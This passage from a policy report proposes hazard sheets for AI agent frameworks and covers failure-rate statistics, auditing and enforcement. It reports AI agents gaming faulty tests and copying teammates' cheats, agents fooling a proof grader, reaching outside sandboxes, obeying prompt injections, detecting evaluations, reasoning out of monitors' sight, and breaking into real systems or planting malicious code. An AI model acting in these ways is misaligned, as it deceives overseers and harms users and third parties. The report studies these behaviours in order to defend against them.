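4. The agent cheats if it writes code that passes the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that had seen only honest work.

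In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

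These experiments are strong evidence that a solo test can miss a serious failure mode, because Vaid changed one feature at a time and kept the model the same. It is less clear how far the numbers generalise, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

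A team at Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among agents even though the team hadn't introduced it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent, working on mathematical proofs, found a way to fool the automatic grader. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. tbreak reports that the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected or tried to warn others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

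Similar incidents have occurred outside research on cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that learned exploits from a shared message board. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have caused less of the behaviour than it seems.

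The sheet needs two rates for this failure mode, one for an agent working alone and one for an agent that can see a failed teammate's work. The first is a baseline, like the placebo column in a drug insert. The sheet should also state whether the framework adds agents' work to a shared memory without checking it, which the maker can determine without running a test.

### The same model in different surroundings

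A framework maker can't simply copy failure rates from the model's system card. The table shows four cases in which a model's failure rate changed greatly with its surroundings:

| Model | Failure | First setting | Second setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Obeyed an injection at least once in 200 attempts | Coding: 0% | Graphical interface: 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | Reached outside the sandbox | Standard prompt: 21% to 32% | Prompt that explains the sandbox and tells the agent to stop and report problems: about 2% or less | 杨 |
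| GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheated on the faulty test | Not told how acceptance works: 4 of 68 | Told that code passing the visible tests is accepted: 30 of 68 | Vaid |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Responded inappropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | No system prompt: 40% | Anthropic's own chat app: 6% | Anthropic |

None of these four results is a clean comparison of two complete frameworks. The coding and graphical tests used different tasks, and the two Luna groups also differed in whether the agent was part of a team. Studies that compared whole frameworks, such as *HarnessRisk* and *ShellBench*, reached different conclusions about how much the framework matters. The four results are still relevant because the framework maker chooses the system prompt, the interface and the safeguards. The Siren result is the most useful because the maker could make the same change in an afternoon.

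### What must accompany a rate

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Framework version and model | Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by a factor of about 13 on the same measure |
| Configuration and permissions | An agent that cannot send mail will score well on leaks by mail |
| Safeguards on or off | Probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 in coding by about two thirds |
| Number of runs and of different scenarios | Ten runs of one scenario reveal less than one run of each of ten |
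| Attempts allowed | In the graphical test, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt, and 78.6% with 200 |
| What counted as a failure, and as a run | Leaving out refusals raised Mythos 5.2's escape rate from 16% to 45% |
| Tester and date | The maker has an interest in the result, and attacks improve |

If any of these is missing, the entry should read "Not tested", even if the maker has a figure. This rule is strict, but it would exclude unexplained figures like those in the GovAI FactSheets.

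### Zero failures and repeated attempts

A clean test result doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Runs without a failure | True rate could still be | Failures in 10,000 tasks |
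|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but "solved" is too strong because, by this rule, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

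Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, even when the success rate per attempt is small. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 2% per attempt, an attacker who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both formulas assume that runs are independent, but they often aren't. The next table compares the second formula with measured results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

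| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, an average of 2% could mean that attacks always work in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, so fifty attempts would do no better than one. But a deployer whose set-up resembles one of the weak scenarios faces a much higher risk than the average. An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

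When a test finds no failures, ignoring this makes a product look safer than the evidence supports. Opus 5.5 cheated in none of the 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3.6% on its cheating rate. But most of Vaid's groups of 84 consisted of six agents on each of 14 problems. If agents on the same problem tend to behave alike, the test is closer to 14 independent runs, for which the exact formula gives a limit of about 19%. The true limit is probably in between. Makers should therefore use many different scenarios before repeating any.

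Agents' failures also aren't independent when the agents can see each other's work, as in Vaid's networks, or when they share a fault. If a framework update breaks an approval gate, every agent that installs it may fail on the same day.

### Marlpit's test results

The maker of Marlpit, the invented framework from the previous section, might report its tests as follows. It ran them itself from 9 to 20 November 2026 on version 2.4 for desktop as shipped, with one named model, default permissions and Marlpit's injection filter on. It counted refusals as runs without a failure. Every test except the injection test used 200 different tasks, each run once.

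| Failure mode | Result | What the result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying injected instructions | 12 of 600 attempts; 5 of 30 scenarios, with 20 attempts each | One scenario in six failed within 20 attempts |
| Destructive or unrequested actions | 0 of 200 | Up to 1.5% |
| Using access nobody granted | 6 of 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Leaking data | Not tested | Unknown |
| Cheating or false reporting | 10 of 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
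| Spreading failures | Not tested | Unknown |

The last row should worry a security reviewer, because by default Marlpit lets an agent start up to five copies of itself. The reviewer could turn delegation off until the maker runs the test.

The bookkeeper needs something shorter, such as "In 200 test tasks, the agent never deleted or changed anything it shouldn't have. In 10,000 tasks, it could still do so up to 150 times."

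### Models that suspect a test

All of these rates could be misleading if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal state. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. The criticism is fair, because without that information nobody can correct the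 published rates for test awareness.

It is unclear how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the Siren test would carry over to ordinary use. According to 杨, Anthropic thinks that training on boundaries may have helped but has not established the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models were behaving better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation.

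Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it recognised a test. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

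But a model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

AISI's researchers investigated their own incident with Mythos 5, in which the model tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even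 when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

The sheet should therefore treat good and bad results differently. A failure shows that the agent can fail in that way, though a test like Siren, which is full of temptations, may exaggerate how often that happens in real work. A clean result is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, and nobody yet knows how much weaker.

Because models may behave differently when they suspect a test, the sheet should give the share of runs in which the model mentioned a possible test and note that it may have suspected one in more runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. The sheet should list failures from real use separately, as a drug insert does.

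Real failures can be hard to find, though. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A volunteer who maintains a framework usually can't see users' transcripts, so an empty list of real failures would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the permissions half of the sheet, because limits that software enforces hold regardless of how the model interprets its situation.

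### Help for attackers and tuning to the test

Publishing an attack's success rate helps attackers somewhat. If 2% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs about 50 attempts on average. But attackers can already measure the rate for an open-source framework, while most deployers can't. The maker should publish the type of attack and its success rate, and keep the wording of any attack that still works private until a fix is available.

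Tuning to the test is the more serious concern. A maker could, for instance, block the exact phrases in the test messages, but a real attacker would use other phrases. Tuning is harder when the test uses an attacker that adapts or material the model hasn't seen. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic kept the 129 web environments in its Opus 4.8 browser test out of the model's training.

The sheet should state whether the framework's developers had seen the scenarios before the test. A maker could publish half of its scenarios, chosen at random, so that customers can repeat them, and keep the other half private. If later versions fail in 1% of the published scenarios but 8% of the private ones, the maker has probably tuned the framework to the published half.

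## How an auditor could check the sheet

A maker can fill in every field of a hazard sheet and still get much of it wrong, as makers of safety data sheets often have. An auditor could look for errors in four ways, listed from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The sheet and the maker's other public documents | A false entry that looks plausible |
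| Permissions | The release, a disposable computer and, ideally, the source code | Behaviour that appears only in conditions the auditor did not create |
| Failure rates | The same model, the maker's scenarios (including unpublished ones) and money for runs | A modest understatement, or an agent that behaves better in tests |
| Incidents | Reports and logs from deployers | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

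### Completeness

A program can check in seconds that every row has a value, that every failure rate comes with a version, a model and a number of runs, and that the signal word follows from the grid. Suppose the maker of Marlpit, the invented framework, labelled it CAUTION although its grid showed code running outside a sandbox without approval. The program would report the contradiction without installing the framework.

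An auditor can also compare the sheet with the maker's other documents. *Honesty is the Best Policy*, a study of the privacy labels in Apple's App Store, found that 97% of apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a privacy policy that indicated otherwise. The labels weren't necessarily wrong, because some developers may have copied their policies from templates.

### Permissions

A well-behaved model might never request a forbidden action, and the auditor would then learn nothing about whether the framework would have blocked it. The solution is to take the model out. A framework acts on whatever tool calls it receives, so a short script can stand in for the model and request everything. For Marlpit, the check could go like this:

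1. Install version 2.4 with its default settings on a disposable computer, with a fake mailbox and marker files.
2. Connect the framework to the script instead of the model.
3. Have the script attempt each of the seven kinds of action through each of the three tools, which makes 21 combinations.
4. Record whether the framework acted, asked for approval or refused, and compare the results with the grid.
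5. Repeat this with the most permissive settings, and press Stop in the middle of a long command.
6. Reconnect the real model, give it ordinary tasks, and compare the framework's log with the actual network traffic and changes on disk.

Steps 1 to 4 would have caught the wrong sandbox default in OpenClaw's January documentation. Reading the source code would reveal routes that the script doesn't try, such as a setting that the maker can change remotely after installation. The maker of a closed-source framework could show its code to the auditor in confidence. If it refuses, the sheet should state that no outsider has read the code.

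A dishonest maker could also write software that detects an audit. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests. Auditors can make detection harder by downloading the framework as any customer would and not announcing the audit.

### What researchers found when they checked app privacy labels

App privacy labels are the closest software precedent for a hazard sheet. Apple has asked developers since December 2020 to declare what data their apps collect, and Google has required something similar since July 2022. Both companies rely on the developer's word. According to 9to5Mac, Apple has said it depends on developers to be honest and responds only when they lie. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) notes that nobody systematically compares Google's labels with what apps do.

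Several research teams have made that comparison. Koch, Wessels and colleagues put invented personal data on iPhones, opened each app without interacting further, and searched its traffic for the data (*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, 2022). Xiao, Li and colleagues used software that clicked through each app (*Lalaine*, 2022). Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues did the same for Android apps (*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, 2024). Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues built hardware that operates Apple's Vision Pro headset (*AVP-Inspect*, 2026).

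| Study | Apps tested | Use of each app | Apps that broke their disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 on iPhone | None after opening | At least 276 (16%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 on iPhone | 3 minutes | 3,423 (67%) |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | 4,157 on Android, in March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3,363 (81%) |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 on Vision Pro | 20 minutes | 188 (58%) |

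The higher rates should be discounted somewhat. Xiao and colleagues favoured apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. Arkalakis and colleagues counted data that an app read on the phone, although Google only requires developers to declare data that leaves it. Network traffic showed that 43% of the Android apps shared data without declaring it. Xiong and colleagues also checked privacy policies and a machine-readable file, which gave apps more ways to fail. Still, even the test that didn't interact with the apps found discrepancies in one in six.

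An auditor who only starts a framework and watches it, without using it, would miss most of what it does. In a trial on 50 Vision Pro apps, automated exploration produced about three times as much traffic as leaving the apps idle.

Many of the false labels were probably honest mistakes. App developers use other companies' code, for instance to show advertisements or count users, and must declare what it collects. Xiao and colleagues read 18 guides that suppliers of such code wrote to help developers fill in the label, and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare this. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), a developer insisted that an app collected no personal data, only "anonymous analytics info" through a Google service.

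Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the discrepancies to the app's own code, so other people's code doesn't explain all of them. Framework makers also depend on tools and add-ons they didn't write. The auditor should therefore test the assembled product instead of relying on the paperwork for each part.

False labels also tend to last. Between March and June 2023, only 81 of the Android apps with discrepancies corrected them, and 72 apps that had been accurate became inaccurate. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for the developers of 119 of the 188 apps they had judged non-compliant. Ten developers replied, and two agreed to improve their disclosures. Several of the others argued that their labels already covered the data or disputed how the researchers had classified it. A hazard sheet will need narrow definitions to avoid such arguments.

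A machine-readable disclosure can also be false. Of the 324 Vision Pro apps, 84 came with a structured privacy file for Apple's automated checks, and 41 of these files were wrong. Twenty-three apps sent data to known tracking services even though their files listed no tracking.

But the study found no app sending out raw sensor data, such as hand movements or scans of the room. Apps can reach the sensors only through Apple's operating system, and they need explicit permission for the more sensitive data. Twenty minutes of testing can't prove that no app ever leaks raw data. Still, the software-enforced limit seems to have held, even though developers' declarations were often wrong. This supports generating the permissions half of a hazard sheet from enforced settings instead of asking the maker to fill it in.

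### Repeating a failure test

Suppose a maker claims that its agent fails in 1% of tasks. The auditor runs 100 fresh tasks and objects if four or more fail. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of an objection is

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(100, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from 0 to 3.

For an honest maker, *p* is 0.01. The chances of zero, one, two and three failures are 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5% and 6.1%, which add up to 98.2%. The auditor therefore wrongly objects about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the chances of those four outcomes add up to 25.8%, so the auditor catches the false claim about 74% of the time.

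More runs mainly help to catch smaller lies. In each row below, the threshold keeps wrongful objections under 2%.

| Runs | Object at | Wrongful objection (true rate 1%) | Caught at 2% | Caught at 3% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 failures | 1.8% | 14% | 35% | 74% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.6% | 21% | 56% | 94% |
| 500 | 11 | 1.3% | 42% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.4% | 71% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

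A maker could therefore report half its true rate, and even an auditor who makes 500 runs would usually miss it. This may be tolerable, because few deployers would decide differently at 2% than at 1%. A fivefold understatement is much more likely to mislead them, and an auditor would usually catch it with 200 runs.

The calculation can also be unfair to honest makers if runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the auditor runs 20 scenarios five times each and the five runs always have the same result, a single bad scenario produces five failures, and the chance of a wrongful objection rises from 2% to 18%. The auditor should use 100 different scenarios instead.

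An auditor who tests more failure modes is more likely to raise a false objection. With six independent tests like this one, an honest maker would face at least one objection about 10% of the time.

The maker's own figure may be wrong by chance. A maker that saw 2 failures in 200 runs can honestly report 1%, although the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. The auditor should compare the new result with the whole range of plausible rates, and shouldn't treat a wrong figure as proof that the maker lied.

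An objection should therefore lead to a second batch of runs before any penalty. If the auditor follows 100 runs with 500 fresh ones, and the maker is penalized only if both batches cross their thresholds, an honest maker with a true rate of 1% is wrongly penalized about once in 4,000 audits (0.018 × 0.013). A maker with a true rate of 5% is still penalized about 74% of the time.

The auditor should choose which rates to test after the maker publishes the sheet, and use the unpublished scenarios to test them. If the company that hosts the model has changed or withdrawn it, nobody can repeat the result, and the maker should note this on the sheet. If the agent recognises tests, more runs won't show how it behaves in normal use, because it could behave differently in both the maker's tests and the auditor's.

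### Comparing incidents with the sheet

The auditor collects reports of harm involving a particular version and checks whether the sheet covers each one. If a user reports that Marlpit deleted files without asking, the "delete" row covers it. If Marlpit forwarded a password to another agent and no row covers this, the sheet is incomplete. A single well-documented report can show that a hazard is missing, though reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

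The reports are hard to get. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from security incidents and near misses, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. SAFE would also publish reusable tests and recommended settings. The coalition's page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

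Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives details of the draft. Members would report an incident if an AI system broke into someone else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, and follow a timetable:

- tell affected organisations as soon as possible (Cybersecurity Dive gives 72 hours for customers)
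- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate
- report on the remedy within 90 days

An Nvidia executive told Axios that the agent's framework is the "flight recorder" because it has access to everything the agent does. If so, investigators would have little to examine if the framework kept poor logs, which is another reason for the sheet to describe its logging.

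As drafted, SAFE would be of limited use to an auditor. Its reports are confidential, and an agent that deletes its own user's mail, as Summer Yue's did, doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of incident. Publishing the framework, version and hazard code for each confirmed incident, without naming the company that reported it, could fix much of this.

Other reporting efforts would help fill the gaps. NIST has presented a working draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, that lists the minimum information an AI incident report should contain. OpenAI has introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes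 each report to every affected company. According to the paper, many researchers currently don't report flaws at all, or tell only one of several affected developers. The centre would suit agent frameworks because a flaw in a widely used tool can affect every framework that connects to it.

### Existing audits and registries

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that already combines several of these checks. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The scheme has 51 requirements, with a yearly review of controls and technical tests at least every quarter, according to the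 listing for Cabahu's *axigetik*, a support service for applicants.

These firms all sell services connected with the certificate, so their praise for it deserves some scepticism. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and AIUC accredits the auditors itself. The certificate shows only that the agent passed, but a deployer needs to know which actions the agent can take without asking. AIUC-1 auditors could check a hazard sheet during the certification visit, since they already look at the code and settings.

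AIUC-1 is also linked to insurance through Lloyd's of London. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder, presents this as giving the tester "skin in the game". An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want strict tests, but it can also protect itself by raising prices or excluding the worst hazards from cover.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for the largest AI developers, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. It recommends Level 1, which involves some outside testing with limited access (Fortune, 2026), as the baseline, and argues that auditors should examine the whole company and see non-public information. Much of this would be excessive for a framework with three maintainers, but grading audits by depth would transfer easily. A hazard sheet should list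 which of the four checks an outsider has done, on which version, and whether that person saw the code.

A registry is a simpler tool. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most capable models with the government before release and confirm or update each entry twice a year. Developers who failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover. Businesses would have to check that the models they use are registered, so an unregistered model would lose customers even if no inspector noticed it. The proposal covers models, not frameworks, but the same customer check could work for hazard sheets.

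### Who could enforce the sheet

| Enforcer | Power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand documents and impose fines | Slow, and tends to punish whatever is easiest to prove, as OSHA does |
| Accredited auditor | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate | The maker usually pays |
| Public buyer | Can refuse to buy | Has no influence over free downloads |
| Package registry | Can label or block a release before anyone installs it | Can afford only automated checks |
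| Insurer | Can raise the price or refuse cover | Many small deployers have no such insurance |
| Court | Can award damages | Acts only after harm, and at great expense |

Package registries, the sites where developers download software, should come first. They are the only enforcers on the list that handle nearly every release of a free framework, and they can act before the bookkeeper installs the framework. A registry could run the completeness check and the scripted permission check on each new version and show "no valid hazard sheet" beside any version that fails.

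A registry with this power may not use it. *KeyDroid* (2025) notes that Google can block an app's updates or remove the app if its label is false. The Android discrepancies still persisted for at least a year after labels became mandatory. A registry that earns money or prestige from popular packages may hesitate to block them. Publishing the results of the automated checks would let outsiders see which failures the registry ignored.

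Public buyers could act next, because they can require a sheet in a contract without waiting for a new law. Regulators and courts are better suited to handling deliberate deception and serious harm, where someone has to compel the maker to hand over internal test results.

### Keeping the sheet tied to the right version

Four events should trigger a change to the sheet:

| Event | What the maker must do |
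|---|---|
| Any release | Regenerate the permissions half |
| A new default model, system prompt, approval gate or filter | Repeat the affected failure tests, or mark the old results with the version they describe |
| Credible evidence of an unlisted hazard | Add the hazard at once, without waiting for an auditor |
| Six months without a release | Confirm that the sheet is still correct |

A framework's maker should be able to add a hazard to the sheet immediately but should have to show evidence before removing one, much like the maker of a brand-name drug.

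The maker can tie a sheet to one version with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The maker puts the release's hash on the sheet and signs it. The user's installer then computes the hash of the downloaded copy and stops if the two differ. This check can't detect changes to a model or tool that runs on another company's servers, so the sheet should list those parts separately and state whether their owners can change them without notice.

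### What the maker may keep private

Some information would help attackers or competitors more than deployers. For advanced models, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that different recipients get different information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, but only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about development. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any.

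A hazard sheet needs only two levels, the public sheet and an annex for auditors. The annex could hold attacks that still work, the design of filters, unpublished test scenarios, and transcripts that contain customers' data. The public sheet would state what kind of material the annex holds and give its hash, so that the maker couldn't change the annex before an audit without being detected. Defaults, maximum permissions and approval gates should always be on the public sheet, because deployers need them to configure the agent.

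### Penalties, volunteers and legal protection

The heaviest penalties should be for false entries, not missing ones, because a false "0 of 200" may lead the deployer to turn off a protection, while "Not tested" is a useful warning. To keep makers from using "Not tested" to hide bad results, a maker that completes a proper test must report the result even if it is bad, and the auditor should be able to ask for the records of every test run on that version.

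Missing entries should still have commercial consequences, such as a notice in the registry or the loss of a public contract. Otherwise, makers would be safest disclosing nothing. The sheet should also discourage blanket warnings. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) classed 11% of 70 labels as over-reporting, including Instagram's, which declared every type of data. On a hazard sheet, a maker who wrote "on" in every row would get a DANGER label and fail the permission check.

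Large fines are a poor substitute for frequent checks. Suppose auditors repeat the tests on 5% of sheets each year (an invented figure), using the 100-run test. If a maker claims a rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%, the test has a 74% chance of catching it, so the maker's overall chance of being caught is 3.7% (0.05 × 0.74). To deter a maker who thinks only about money, the fine would have to be about 27 times the profit from the lie. An automated permission check doesn't need such large fines because it runs on every release.

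Volunteers should have to publish the generated permissions half of the sheet, correct confirmed errors, and not claim tests they haven't run. They shouldn't have to measure failure rates or monitor users, and should face fines only for deliberate falsehoods. A company that sells the framework or a service built on it should take on the remaining duties for the version it sells.

An approved sheet should not shield a framework's maker from lawsuits the way an approved label now shields pesticide makers from many claims after *Monsanto v. Durnell*. A 100-run audit misses a fivefold understatement a quarter of the time, so it is far too weak a basis for stopping an injured customer from suing. A court could still count an accurate, prominent warning in the maker's favour.

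The case for protecting makers who report their own mistakes is stronger. A maker that corrects a false entry before anyone complains should pay no regulatory penalty, though customers could still sue over any harm. SAFE's draft has no formal protection of this kind. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but support for a draft is weak evidence that companies will disclose damaging facts about themselves.

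### The cost of checking

Audits could easily cost more than a small project can afford. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may get AIUC-1 certification in five to ten weeks. A framework with weekly releases would put out five to ten new versions in that time, and a volunteer has no governance department. If every framework needed a full audit, many volunteers would stop publishing or ignore the rule, and large companies would gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

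The cost depends heavily on which checks are compulsory. If a run costs $3 in model use (an invented figure), 100 runs cost $300 for each failure mode, and 1,000 runs cost $3,000. Writing good scenarios and investigating incidents would probably cost much more, because both take skilled people. The permission check needs no model for most of its steps, and once somebody has written the script for one framework, much of it would work for others. The duties can therefore come in tiers:

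| Tier | Which frameworks | Checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every framework in a package registry | Completeness and scripted permissions, on each release | The registry |
| Standard | Frameworks that a company sells or builds a paid service on | Also 200 runs on each of two failure modes a year, chosen by the auditor, and a yearly comparison with incidents | The company |
| High | Configurations for work such as hospital records or large payments | Also a code review, and 500 runs on every relevant failure mode before a major change | The deployer and the company |

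Some dangerous products would still get only the basic checks. OpenClaw became popular within weeks, with no company selling it. For a free framework that popular, the registry or a public fund could pay for the standard tier, ideally using an auditor the maintainers don't choose. Until someone pays, the sheet would list its failure rates as "Not tested", but the bookkeeper would still have a checked answer on whether the agent asks before deleting a file.
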